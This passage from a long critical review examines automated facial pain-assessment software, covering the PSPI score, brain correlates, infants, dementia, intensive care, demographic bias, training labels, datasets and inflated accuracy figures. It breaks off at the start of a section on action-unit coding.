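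Kunz and colleagues propose that narrowing the eyes mainly protects them, while movements such as lowering the brows and raising the lip mainly communicate. If they are right, the PSPI adds movements with different functions. A face with only eye tightening at 4 gets the same score as a face with only brow lowering at 4, even though eye tightening may be a better indicator of pain intensity.

Seeing someone else's pained face beforehand can strengthen a person's own facial response to pain (Göller, Reicherts and colleagues, 2024, *Vicarious facilitation of facial responses to pain*). It can also strengthen other responses to pain, so the painful heat may hurt more. The stronger expression is therefore not clear evidence that the face is mainly a message.

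The scans support a partial link between the face and pain. Areas that process pain are more active during grimaces, but the signature that best predicts grimaces does not detect pain when the face is still.

### Why a brain correlate does not validate a face score

Validating facial software against the Facial Expression of Pain Signature would be circular, because researchers trained that brain signature on coded faces. Software that measured facial movement well would tend to agree with it, whether or not either measured pain. The Neurologic Pain Signature avoids this problem, but the evidence that it measures pain is how well it predicts what people report, so it cannot replace a comparison with self-report.

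Nor can a developer link the face to pain through the brain by joining two moderate correlations. If a facial score has a correlation of *a* with a brain pattern, and the brain pattern has a correlation of *b* with pain, the correlation between the facial score and pain can lie anywhere in this range:

*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

If both correlations are 0.54, the figure for the facial signature, the correlation between the facial score and pain could be anything from −0.42 to 1. The two correlations, if equal, would have to exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the facial score rises with pain. Only a direct comparison of the facial score with pain reports can show whether it does.

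A brain pattern that tracks pain in one person may not track it in another. In *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) scanned two people with fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread chronic pain, over more than half a year. One had 23 sessions and the other 28, each with three ten-minute scans during which they continuously rated their pain. The team trained a separate model for each person on how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together.

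Each model predicted changes in its own participant's pain from minute to minute and from session to session. For the first participant, the correlations between predicted and reported pain ranged from 0.40 to 0.61. But neither model could predict the other participant's pain. Lee and Woo (2026) report in *Intensive longitudinal brain imaging reveals personalized signatures of chronic pain*, a summary of the study, that the two models shared none of their five most important brain regions. Four or five sessions, which they describe as a conventional amount of data, were not enough to train a working model.

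Two patients are too few to estimate how often such models fail to transfer between people, and the result concerns pain that comes and goes by itself. Signatures of heat pain such as the NPS work across people, probably in part because the experimenter gives everyone a similar stimulus. Still, the study shows that a brain model can be accurate for the person it was trained on and useless for another patient. Validating a facial score against such a model in one person would therefore not show whether the score works for anyone else.

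In *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings*, Saal, Khambhati and colleagues (2026) also trained separate models for each of six patients with chronic nerve pain, using recordings from electrodes inside their brains. The models distinguished high from low pain better than chance in five of the six. In the typical patient, a model scored a random high-pain moment above a random low-pain one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

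The brain's response to pain varies between people more in some areas than in others, which is one reason a single model may not suit everyone. *Individual variability in brain representations of pain* (2022) found the largest differences in areas that included parts of the prefrontal cortex, and more stable patterns in areas that handle touch and movement. It confirmed this in a separate group of 124 people. The prefrontal cortex also appears to restrain the grimace, so its variability may make the relation between pain and facial expression differ from person to person.

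Personal models have not yet been shown to be specific to pain either. Lee and Woo acknowledge that they did not test whether their models respond to pain itself or to something that varies with it, such as fatigue or low mood. The method also requires patients to rate their own pain for hours in a scanner, which the people who most need a substitute for self-report cannot do.

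## From people who can report pain to people who cannot

Most of what researchers know about the pain face comes from people who could also say how much it hurt. The argument for using machine pain scores on people who cannot goes like this:

1. In people who can report their pain, facial movement tracks the pain.
2. People who cannot report their pain feel it and show it in the same way.
3. So facial movement tracks pain in them too.

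The adult studies found only a loose link between facial expression and reported pain. Even if people who cannot report pain were otherwise like everyone else, their faces would not be a better guide to their pain.

The assumption that people who cannot report pain show it in their faces as others do could fail in two ways. A man with severe dementia might feel pain as sharply as ever but grimace less, so software would miss it. Software would also wrongly detect pain in a very premature baby who grimaced without feeling any. Because these people cannot give pain ratings to compare with their faces, researchers instead compare the face during a painful procedure with the face during a harmless imitation of it, record the brain's response, study people with mild dementia who can still answer, or treat suspected pain and see whether the behaviour changes.

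### Infants

Newborns in hospital often need a heel lance, a small cut that lets staff collect blood. Researchers can record babies during this procedure without causing pain just for research. Staff often score the response with the Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP), which has seven items worth up to 3 points each. *The influence of skin-to-skin contact on Cortical Activity during Painful procedures*, a trial protocol, lists the items as three facial movements (bulging brows, squeezed eyes and a deepened fold beside the nose), heart rate, blood oxygen, and the baby's maturity and state of alertness. The original scale gives extra points to very premature or sleeping babies because they tend to react less. This adjustment is based on the assumption that the same pain shows less in some babies than in others.

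Slater, Cantarella and colleagues (2008), in *How well do clinical pain assessment tools reflect pain in infants?*, compared PIPP scores with brain responses in 12 babies over 33 heel lances. They shone near-infrared light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The brain response had a correlation of 0.57 with the full PIPP score and 0.74 with the facial items alone. This link is much closer than the one between adults' faces and their pain ratings. But on 13 of the 33 occasions the baby's face did not change, and on 10 of those the brain still responded (Medical Xpress, *Better tools needed for assessing infant pain*, 2008). Even software that read faces perfectly would have found no sign of pain on any of those 13 occasions.

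The babies had nearly three lances each on average, so a few babies who seldom grimace could account for most of the still faces. A response in the cortex could also be nociception rather than pain. According to *Prefrontal Cortical Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Acute Pain Assessment in Infants*, some infants show the opposite mismatch, reacting visibly although neither light sensors nor scalp electrodes detect a brain response.

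In *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants* (2017), Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues continued this research at University College London with 56 newborns. They recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG). The lance produced a distinct brain response in 67% of the babies with usable recordings and a pained face in 51%. The correlation between the size of the brain response and the facial score was only 0.28, which could be due to chance.

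The researchers then divided 28 of the babies by the level of cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva. The correlation was 0.60 in the 14 less stressed babies and 0.14 in the 14 more stressed ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that stress disrupts the link between the face and the brain. Their sample is too small to establish this, since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. There is somewhat better evidence that stressed babies had larger brain responses without grimacing more. If so, a camera would be least informative for babies who have already been through many procedures. Jones and colleagues also caution that nobody knows whether a larger brain signal means more pain.

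In *EEG, behavioural and physiological recordings following a painful procedure in human neonates*, 60% of babies had scores on the PIPP, a bedside pain scale, that indicated mild pain or none after a heel lance. The average score was 7, compared with 4 after a harmless imitation of the procedure. The lance may have barely hurt most of these babies, or it may have hurt them without their showing it.

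Rebeccah Slater's group at Oxford later tested whether babies' faces respond differently to a painful event and a harmless one. For *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation* (2018), Green, Hartley and colleagues filmed 105 babies of 28 to 41 weeks' gestation during a heel lance. As a control, they also filmed the babies while holding the same device against the foot, turned so that the blade never touched the skin. Overall, 69% of the babies made a pained face after the real lance and 24% after the control.

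Babies under 32 weeks were about as likely to grimace at the control as at the cut, and they grimaced for about as long. The responses began to differ at about 33 weeks. In babies older than 33.9 weeks, the grimace typically lasted nearly 8 seconds longer after the cut. Brain activity specific to painful events appeared over the same period, in 1 of 8 babies under 32 weeks and 27 of 33 over 33.9 weeks.

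Green and colleagues offer two opposite interpretations for the youngest babies. Both events may distress them, in which case they may need pain relief for procedures that older babies tolerate. Or they may not consciously feel pain at all. Their facial expressions don't show which interpretation is right, and a program trained on full-term babies would give them a score in either case. The researchers add that a heel lance is fairly mild and that a more painful procedure might produce distinct expressions at a younger age.

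Adding other measurements reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Van der Vaart, Duff and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal pain assessment improves discrimination between noxious and non‐noxious stimuli in infants*, combined facial movement, leg reflexes, brain activity, heart rate and blood oxygen in babies of at least 34 weeks. They trained a program on 77 babies and tested it on 32 others. It told the real lance from the control with 81% accuracy, better than with any single measure, but this is an easier task than judging how much the lance hurt.

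Some treatments may reduce facial signs of pain without reducing the brain's response. Jones and colleagues cite studies in which infants' pain behaviour decreased but the related brain activity did not. Sugar solution, which nurses often give before a lance, may be an example. According to *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, another trial protocol, a trial that measured brain activity cast doubt on whether sugar relieves pain. If that doubt is justified, software that scores facial expressions could record pain relief in a baby whose brain was responding as strongly as before.

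### Dementia

The assumption that people show pain in the same way is better supported for people with dementia than for very premature babies. In 2007 Miriam Kunz and colleagues applied painless and painful pressure to older people with and without dementia and coded their faces with FACS. *Using observational facial descriptors to infer pain* (Lautenbacher, Walz and Kunz, 2018) reports that the patients' facial responses were as specific to pain as those of healthy people, even when their dementia was too advanced for them to rate their pain.

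Lautenbacher and colleagues then asked which signs an ordinary observer can use. They showed 32 nurses and 30 people from other occupations 40 silent clips of 20 older people, half of whom had mild to moderate dementia. Each person appeared once under painless and once under painful pressure. The observers scored 12 descriptions taken from established pain scales for dementia.

| Description | Share of painful clips in which observers chose it | Scored higher in painful clips than painless ones? |
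|---|---|---|
| Looking tense | 83% | Yes |
| Frowning | 80% | Yes |
| Looking sad | 76% | No |
| Looking frightened | 70% | Yes |
| Narrowed eyes | 61% | Yes |
| Tightened lips | 58% | Yes, but by less than the others |
| Empty gaze | 57% | No, lower |
| Raised upper lip | 54% | Yes |
| Open mouth | 53% | Yes |
| Seeming uninterested | 47% | No, lower |
| Teary eyes | 32% | Only in people with dementia |
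| Closed eyes | 26% | Only in people with dementia |

Observers saw sadness in most of the painful clips, but about as often in clips without pain, so a carer could learn little about pain from a "sad" label. Closed eyes, which add a point to the PSPI, were more common during painful pressure in people with dementia and less common in healthy people. With only ten people in each group, that difference could be due to chance in who was filmed.

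The observers were good at telling painful clips from painless ones, and did better with the patients than with the healthy people. But the seven most useful descriptions together explained only 9% of the variation in how much pain people reported, and the observers' overall impression of how much it hurt explained less than 1%. Nurses did no better than the other observers, though they saw only faces, without the background information they would have on a ward.

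All the patients in the clips could rate their own pain, because the researchers left out anyone too impaired to answer. The patients scored 17 out of 30 on average on a common test of mental ability. Lautenbacher and colleagues are confident that the findings hold for more advanced dementia, given the 2007 results. That is reasonable for whether a face changes when something hurts, but weaker for how much pain the face shows, because they could check that only in people who gave ratings.

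Browne and colleagues studied people closer to those the software is meant for, including 48 care-home residents with dementia and severe difficulty communicating, as well as older adults who lived independently. A physiotherapist moved each person's limbs to find painful areas. Across both groups, the average score on the PSPI movements was 2.55 at rest and 4.32 during the examination. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person under examination would score higher than a randomly chosen person at rest about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

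Closed eyes add a point and some people were in pain at rest, so a resting score of 2.55 does not indicate a coding error. The independent participants rated their pain at 1.8 out of 10 on average before the examination. Fear or effort may also explain part of the rise in facial scores during the examination.

*Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (Smrke, Milošič and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and extracted 211 signs that researchers had linked to pain. Facial expressions appeared in 20 of the studies. The evidence was mixed for several signs, including grimacing, looking sad, lowered brows, tightened eyelids and a raised upper lip. The last three are among the six movements in the PSPI. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, and some studies did not report how strong the links were, so a mixed result may reflect weak research rather than an unreliable sign.

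Many of the studies also checked one observational scale against another. The developers of PainChek, for example, compared an early version with the Abbey scale. As with FLACC and the emotion software, two measures that respond to the same behaviour can agree even if neither measures pain.

The list of signs includes opposites, such as pacing and reluctance to move, or screaming and unusual silence. People in pain may show any of these signs, but so may people who are hungry, frightened or bored. Smrke and colleagues note that wandering and aggression overlap with the agitation that dementia itself causes, and suggest that this may explain some of the inconsistent results. The signs are more useful as changes from a person's usual behaviour. Pacing is weak evidence of pain in a man who paces every afternoon, but if he suddenly stops, a carer should look for a cause.

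Treatment gives a more direct test. The review includes a trial of 352 people with dementia in which pacing and verbal aggression decreased after staff treated their pain. This suggests that pain caused some of the agitation, but strong painkillers can make people drowsy, which would also reduce pacing. The trial also measured agitation rather than facial expression. A similar experiment could test a machine pain score by checking whether it falls after effective pain relief and stays the same after a placebo.

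### Intensive care

Patients in intensive care may be able to report their pain one day and not the next. Sedation, breathing tubes and paralysing drugs differ in how they prevent reporting and how they affect the face.

A breathing tube stops a patient from speaking, but an awake patient can often still nod or point to a number. Staff should try this before using a camera. The tube also holds the mouth open, and tape may cover the cheeks and upper lip. If the software cannot detect movement of the nose and upper lip, the highest possible PSPI falls from 16 to 11. Software that treats an open mouth as a sign of pain could instead score too high because of the tube.

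Sedatives reduce movement as well as awareness, and many do not relieve pain. A sedated patient with a still face may be comfortable, or in pain but too drowsy to grimace. Taati and colleagues note that developers have built facial pain systems for partly sedated patients. Even if such a system works under light sedation, its errors are likely to change as the dose rises.

Paralysing drugs, which doctors sometimes use to help a ventilator work, stop all facial movement without removing consciousness or pain. A paralysed patient would have a PSPI of 0, or 1 with closed eyes, however much pain they were in. The software should report only that it cannot assess the patient. The checklists that nurses commonly use in intensive care, the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool and the Behavioural Pain Scale, also fail because they depend on movement.

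The camera's position may matter less. Browne and colleagues filmed people from several angles as they lay down. Trained coders' average score for the examination was nearly the same from the side of the face alone (4.24) as from all the views together (4.32). Software trained on front views could do worse with a side view, though.

Many intensive care patients regain the ability to answer within days, so researchers could compare a machine score with a patient's own ratings as the sedation wears off. The comparison would cover only lighter sedation, but these patients would be closer to the target group than healthy students are.

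### Faces that move differently

Parkinson's disease often reduces spontaneous facial movement, which clinicians call a masked face. A person with Parkinson's can be in severe pain and look calm or uninterested. Pain is common in the disease, so a threshold that developers set using other people would probably miss a good deal of it. The early studies of PainChek's predecessor provide little evidence on whether this happens, because they included 40 and 34 people with dementia, of whom only about two in each study had dementia linked to Parkinson's.

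Facial palsy weakens the facial muscles, usually on one side. If software averages the two sides of the face, a brow lowering scored 4 on the healthy side and 0 on the weak side becomes 2. Using the stronger side would avoid this error, unless both sides are weak. Taati and colleagues point out that facial weakness after a stroke is common in older adults, and that existing training images do not capture the uneven faces it produces.

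One remedy is to compare each patient with a neutral picture of the same person, as a Canadian pain model called PwCT does. This reduces the effect of wrinkles and of a face that is uneven at rest, but it cannot recover movements that the muscles no longer make.

Autism raises a different problem, because the facial muscles work normally. Some autistic people use facial expressions less than others do, or in ways that strangers find hard to interpret, and some speak little or not at all. This does not mean they feel less pain. A parent or regular carer may know that a particular sound or a refusal to eat is a sign of pain, but software trained on typical grimaces would not detect these signs.

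### Age, sex and ethnicity

Studies of European and Chinese volunteers and of patients with shoulder pain suggest that people from different groups share the general form of the pain face. There is less evidence that groups show pain equally strongly, and in the heat experiments women's faces moved more than men's. Research on ethnicity mostly concerns the expressions people imagine or the contexts in which expressions appear, rather than the faces of people who were in pain and rated their pain.

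Software can add its own errors to these differences. In *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, Green, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained four programs on videos of 25 people with shoulder pain, 13 women and 12 men. They counted a frame as pain if its PSPI was above 0. The table gives the share of these pain frames that each program missed, calculated from the paper's counts.

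| Program | Missed in men | Missed in women |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, linear | 17.0% | 9.4% |
| Support vector machine, non-linear | 18.6% | 9.5% |
| Convolutional neural network | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Vision transformer | 5.2% | 2.6% |

All four programs missed pain frames in men about twice as often as in women. One likely reason is that the women's videos gave the programs about twice as many pain frames to learn from. The researchers accidentally worsened this imbalance when they created extra pain images to even out the numbers of pain and no-pain images. They ended up with 27,384 training images of women and 20,630 of men.

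The overall accuracies, from 95% to 98%, overstate how well the programs would work on new patients, because the researchers trained and tested them on frames from the same people. With so few people, one or two unusual men could account for much of the gap between the sexes.

The programs' errors would add to any difference in how strongly people show pain. If 100 women and 100 men were in equal pain, and 60 of the women and 45 of the men showed it, a program with the convolutional network's miss rates would detect pain in about 56 of the women and 38 of the men. The study would count as errors only the roughly 4 women and 7 men who showed pain and were missed. A man in pain with a still face would have a PSPI of 0, so the study would treat "no pain" as the correct label.

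Age is a larger concern because the software is meant for older people. Taati and colleagues note that common collections of facial images cover people aged 18 to 30 or up to 66, while the average resident in long-term care is over 83. Wrinkles and less elastic skin change how facial movements look. To test for such biases, the team used a commercial image generator to create 5,355 imaginary people in two age groups (20 to 35 and 75 to 93) and five ethnic groups. Each person has one neutral picture and one showing either pain or another expression, such as laughing.

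The team first ran the pictures through FaceReader, a commercial program that measures action units. It could not detect a face in some pictures, so it gave no measurements for them.

| Ethnic group | No face found, neutral pictures | No face found, pain pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7% | 29.9% |
| South Asian | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 3.3% |

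FaceReader failed to score faces most often when they showed pain, and about eight times as often for Black faces in pain as for white faces in pain. It also failed on 6.8% of older faces, compared with 1.2% of younger ones, and on 6.6% of men, compared with 2.0% of women. A study that reports accuracy only for the faces a program managed to score would leave out all of these failures. On a ward, staff could mistake a missing score for a sign that the patient has no pain.

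Taati and colleagues also tested PwCT, which its developers had trained partly on videos of older adults with and without dementia. They measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen picture of a face in pain higher than a randomly chosen picture of a face without pain, where guessing would give 50%. The model did so 73% of the time for younger faces and 66% for older ones, and 75% for women and 67% for men. The rate ranged from 67% to 72% across ethnic groups, but fell to 62% for older East Asian faces. Of the 95 older adults in the training videos, 74 were women, which may help explain the difference between the sexes.

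An important weakness of these results is that the people in the pictures were not real and felt no pain. The team asked the generator for people "in pain" or with particular movements, such as a lowered brow, so the pictures reflect how the generator draws pain. If it draws pain less clearly on older or male faces, the model will do worse on those faces even if it is not biased. The failures to find a face are harder to attribute to the generator, because they fit earlier findings that facial software works less well on darker skin.

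Training on older faces did not fully solve the problem. A new model trained only on the older synthetic faces did worse on older faces (64%) than one trained only on younger faces (70%). Adding the older synthetic faces to real videos improved average precision on real older adults, but only by 2.4 percentage points. A care home choosing such software should therefore ask for its error rates in people of its residents' age and ethnicity, including how often it fails to detect a face.

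## What machine pain scores are trained to match

Developers adjust pain software until its output matches the labels on its training videos, so the score estimates whatever those labels measure. Two programs could analyse the same face and both return a 7, with one estimating how hard the facial muscles are working and the other estimating the pain rating the patient would give.

### Four kinds of label

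| Label | Where it comes from | What a score trained on it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| PSPI | Coders grade the facial movements in each frame | How strongly the face makes the pain movements |
| Stimulus strength | The experimenter's setting on a heat probe or electrical stimulator | Which setting the experimenter chose |
| Self-report | The patient's rating, usually one per video | The number the patient would give |
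| Observer rating | A carer's total on an observational scale | The total a carer would give |

PSPI labels are plentiful because a short video has hundreds of frames and coders can grade each one. But a patient whose face shows no pain is labeled 0, even if the pain is severe. *Pain in 3D* (Lin, Mehraban and colleagues, 2025) describes the PSPI as strongly correlated with self-report, citing Prkachin and Solomon's study of shoulder patients. Bi and colleagues cite the same study but give the correlation as 0.36 to 0.37 and call it moderate. A correlation of that size means reported pain accounts for only about 13% of the variance in PSPI. Software that reproduced the PSPI perfectly in those patients would have the same moderate correlation with their reported pain.

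Experimenters know the strength of a stimulus exactly and can collect thousands of such labels in a laboratory. But the same heat can hurt one volunteer much more than another. Researchers at the University of Canberra adjusted for this in AI4Pain, a set of videos of 65 volunteers who received electrical pulses. They set the "low pain" current at each volunteer's pain threshold and the "high pain" current at the most the volunteer would tolerate. These labels depend partly on self-report, since only the volunteer can say when the current starts to hurt.

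Self-report is the closest of the four to pain as the IASP defines it, but it gives the software little to learn from because patients usually give one rating for a whole video. Bi and colleagues cut one-minute recordings into five-second clips and gave each clip the patient's rating. If a patient who reports a pain of 8 grimaces in only one of the twelve clips, the program trains on eleven nearly neutral faces labeled 8. It may learn to associate a rating of 8 with the patient's glasses or the lighting in the room.

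An observer's pain rating is partly a judgement of the patient's face. *AI pain recognition system could help detect patients' pain* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes research on surgical patients that used the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT), on which staff score facial expression, body movement and muscle tension. Software trained to match CPOT scores therefore learns, in part, to reproduce staff judgements of the patient's facial expression.

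According to HealthDay's *ASA*, a news report on the same research, Heintz and colleagues trained software on 143,293 images of 69 patients. It was 88% accurate when the label was the CPOT and 66% accurate when the label was the patient's own rating. The cut-offs probably explain some of this gap. The researchers counted any self-rating above 0 as pain, even a 1, which might not show in the face, but counted a CPOT score as pain only if it was 3 or higher. Even so, a hospital that saw only the 88% figure would have a poor idea of how often the software agrees with patients.

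### The videos

Researchers have tested pain software most often on the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive, which Prkachin and Solomon helped to publish. It contains 200 videos of 25 people with shoulder pain, with a PSPI score for each of 48,398 frames and a self-report for each video. Of the 45 studies in a 2024 review, 33 used it, so much of the field's evidence comes from the same 25 people.

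| Dataset | People | Recordings | Source of pain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 people with shoulder pain | 200 videos of 5 to 30 seconds | Shoulder movement | PSPI and self-report |
| BioVid | 87 healthy volunteers | 8,700 clips of 5.5 seconds | Heat at four strengths | Stimulus strength |
| MIntPAIN | 20 participants | 9,366 sequences from three types of camera | Electrical pulses at four strengths | Stimulus strength |
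| AI4Pain | 65 volunteers | 10-second videos | Electrical pulses at two strengths | Stimulus strength |
| SMP | 36 clinic patients with chronic pain | 72 videos of about a minute | The patient's own condition | Self-report |

The BioVid figures cover one of the dataset's two parts. The other part has 8,600 clips, recorded while volunteers wore facial sensors. To train their yes-or-no pain classifier, Wu and colleagues kept only the clips with no pain or the strongest heat, 6,920 in all. This makes the classifier's task easier than a nurse's, because the clips include no intermediate levels of pain.

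Strong facial expressions of pain are very rare in these collections. Fewer than 10 of the 48,398 UNBC-McMaster frames have a PSPI above 13. Researchers cannot ethically cause severe pain to collect more examples, so Lin and colleagues generated 82,500 images of 2,500 invented people, choosing the PSPI of each face. Training on these images first raised the correlation between their network's scores and the coders' PSPI on real faces from 0.36 to 0.53. For the Canadian model PwCT, the correlation rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. The invented faces helped a network that needed more data, but they cannot show how real people look in severe pain.

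Severe pain is less rare by patients' own ratings than by PSPI. Patients rated their pain 8 to 10 in 15 of the 64 SMP videos that Bi and colleagues used to test their software, yet most recordings have almost no frames with a high PSPI. Strong expressions are scarcer than people in severe pain, so adding more clinic patients won't necessarily fix the shortage.

Because few frames show pain, accuracy is also misleading. If 90 of 100 frames show no pain, a program that labels every frame "no pain" is 90% accurate but never detects pain.

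### A pooled accuracy of 98%

The highest summary figures come from *Application of AI in Multilevel Pain Assessment Using Facial Images* (2024), the review of 45 studies by Huo, Yu and colleagues. Their meta-analysis gave 98% for both sensitivity and specificity, and they concluded that software can accurately assess pain intensity from facial images.

The pooled figures cover only eight programs from six studies, because most other studies did not report the counts that a meta-analysis needs. All six used the PSPI as the reference standard, and their programs classified faces by whether the PSPI was above a cut-off such as 0, 3 or 9. The 98% therefore means that software can nearly match a coder's score. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated the PSPI as a measure of an individual's pain, and they found a high risk of bias in every study they reviewed.

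A program's score also depends on how researchers divide their data into training and test sets. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a program that trains on one and is tested on the other can score well by recognising the person. Researchers usually guard against this with leave-one-subject-out testing, in which they train the program on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person in turn. Huo and colleagues do not list this method for any of the six studies they pooled.

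In 2012, Hammal and Cohn tested a program that sorted UNBC-McMaster frames into four levels of PSPI. When they divided the data into five parts for cross-validation, the program's F1 score was 0.96. F1 combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. With leave-one-subject-out testing, which tests the program on a person left out of its training data, F1 fell to 0.67 and agreement with the coders' PSPI (the ICC) fell from 0.85 to 0.55.

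Cascella, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)*, reviewed 25 studies of adults and found accuracies from about 70% to over 90%. They did not pool the results, because the datasets, methods and outcomes differed too much. The studies ranged in size from fewer than 30 volunteers to hundreds of patients, and few researchers had tested their software on data from elsewhere.

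### More levels, new people and new datasets

Telling strong pain from none is the easiest version of the task, and accuracy falls as researchers add pain levels. The table shows results on people the software had not seen during training. Random guessing would be right half the time with two levels, a third of the time with three and a fifth of the time with five.

| Dataset and year | Levels | Accuracy | Random guessing |
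|---|---|---|---|
| BioVid, 2022 | 2 (no pain, strongest heat) | 73.2% | 50% |
| AI4Pain, 2026 | 3 | 56.0% | 33% |
| BioVid, 2020 | 5 | 36.6% | 20% |
| SMP, 2026 | 5 | 25.5% | 20% |

The 73.2% comes from a program by Patania and colleagues that analyses the positions of points on the face. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management*, a 2026 review, describes it as the best on that test at the time. Cascella and colleagues list a 2024 program that reached 79.9% on BioVid.

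The three-level result comes from *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which divides the face into quarters before a network analyses it. It is the highest accuracy among the methods the team compared on AI4Pain, but the test group was only 12 people. The same design was 45.0% accurate on the 12 other people the team used to choose its settings. The 11-point difference between two groups of 12 suggests that small differences between rival programs mean little.

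Higher cut-offs cause a similar problem. In Lin and colleagues' tests on unseen people, F1 fell from 0.59 when a PSPI of 1 counted as pain to 0.51 at a cut-off of 2 and 0.44 at 3. The network still ranked the faces about as well, with an 86% to 89% chance of scoring a random pain frame above a random pain-free one. But there were fewer pain frames to find, so false alarms more easily outnumbered correct detections.

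Moving a program to a different dataset usually lowers its accuracy further. A 2025 program by Morsali and Ghaffari told pain from no pain with 98.8% accuracy on UNBC-McMaster, but with 78% accuracy in a test across datasets with BioVid. When Bi and colleagues trained their network on SMP and tested it on UNBC-McMaster, using five levels of self-reported pain in both, it was right at most 28% of the time. They also took a network trained on BioVid and retrained only its final stage on SMP, and its results were close to chance.

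Some of the accuracy a program loses on a new dataset is due to different labels rather than different faces. BioVid has different people, cameras and lighting from UNBC-McMaster, but a program trained on UNBC-McMaster may also have to predict a heat setting after learning to predict a PSPI score. Testing on a second dataset with the same kind of label would separate these causes, so the drop between SMP and UNBC-McMaster is more informative than most.

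Only three of the 45 studies in Huo and colleagues' review tested software on data from a separate source. In one, the software had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 70%. In another, it ranked pairs of faces correctly about 70% of the time. The third reported correlations of 0.48 to 0.70 with the PSPI across its internal and external tests. These results are far below the pooled 98% and closer to what a hospital should expect from software developed elsewhere.

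### Patients after surgery

Hospital patients have kinds of pain that researchers cannot cause in a laboratory, and those recovering from surgery can usually rate it. *Artificial intelligence to evaluate postoperative pain based on facial expression recognition* (2022), by Fontaine, Vielzeuf and colleagues, was an early large attempt to predict these ratings from the face. The team trained a network on 2,810 facial expressions from 1,189 patients before and after surgery, using each patient's rating on the 0–10 numeric rating scale (NRS) as the label. On a test set of 120 images, the network's score matched the patient's exactly 53% of the time, and the average error was 2.4 points.

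These two figures imply that the network was usually either exactly right or badly wrong. If the average error includes the exact answers, the other 47% of scores were wrong by about 5 points on average (2.4 ÷ 0.47), which could turn a 2 into a 7.

The network detected 89.7% of pain ratings of 4 or more and 77.5% of ratings of 7 or more. When 33 nurses judged pain from the face alone, they detected 44.9% and 17.0% respectively, and gave the exact rating 14.9% of the time. The paper's abstract doesn't report specificity, which matters because a program that called every patient's pain severe would detect 100% of these ratings. The team describes the test as external, but Huo and colleagues classify it as a split of the same data. The comparison is good evidence that nurses underestimate pain when they have only a picture, but a nurse on a ward can also talk to the patient.

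Later studies have mostly used fewer patients. Cascella and colleagues list a study of 155 people recorded after stomach surgery, in which software using the face ranked patients by pain correctly 93% of the time. They also list a study of 3,411 images of surgical patients, in which the figure for severe pain was about 90%. Both figures measure ranking, so neither shows how close the software's score would be to the patient's own rating.

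Two studies from April 2026 also use emotion-category software. Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, combined it with action units to assess 50 patients waking from anaesthesia. They calibrated the system to each patient's own baseline, a sensible response to the differences between people's faces. Uejima, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Estimation of Numerical Rating Scale (NRS) Scores*, estimated an NRS rating from seven emotion probabilities. Both systems again rely on the uncertain inference from face to emotion, even if the final output is a pain score. Dabbagh and Madadi (2026), in *Comment on*, a letter about the first study, argue that agreement with existing pain measures is not enough, because clinicians also need to know what the facial outputs mean.

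### Adding signals from the body

Combining the face with other signals tends to help, but usually by only a few points. Each comparison in the table tests one method on the face alone, the body signal alone and both together. The body signal in AI4Pain is blood oxygen in the brain, measured with near-infrared light.

| Method on AI4Pain (three levels) | Face | Brain signal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
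| Simple classifier | 40.1% | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| Larger network, 2025 | 53.7% | 52.6% | 55.7% |

Adding facial data to the brain signal made the simple classifier's result worse. Gkikas and colleagues reached 56.0% from video alone, slightly above the best combination, so better analysis of the face improved results about as much as adding a sensor.

Larger gains appear in smaller studies. *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment*, a 2025 review of tools for children, describes software that assessed pain after surgery from facial video and skin conductance. The software reached 90.91% accuracy, with 100% sensitivity and 81.82% specificity. These percentages would fit a test with as few as 22 cases, 11 with significant pain and 11 without, in which the software made two mistakes. In a test that small, one more mistake would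 have lowered the accuracy to 86%.

El Othmani and Naouali (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, trained a program on artificial data and unlabelled recordings, with no labelled examples of real pain. On BioVid, the program reached 74.6% with video and 78.3% with body signals added. The paper's figures need confirmation, because its table of results by ethnic group lists 300 UNBC-McMaster cases, but it gives the archive's size as 200 videos of 25 people.

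Body signals can also predict pain less accurately than the face. Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning model of facial expression outperforms models using analgesia nociception index*, found that facial software predicted pain after surgery better than either vital signs or an index intended to track nociception.

Cascella and colleagues conclude that combining the face with other signals consistently outperforms using the face alone, particularly for intensive care patients with partly covered faces and people with dementia. But their table lists the two studies they cite for these groups as analysing video of the face, so those studies don't support the claim for these patients. Laboratory tests also favour body signals, because these signals respond to fear as well as pain and the volunteers are calm when nothing hurts.

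### How well software codes action units

Software that calculates a PSPI must first detect the facial movements. In *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022) compared version 7 of FaceReader with two certified human coders on 400 five-second clips of 40 adults during painful heat. The table covers the movements in the PSPI and the two most common mouth movements.

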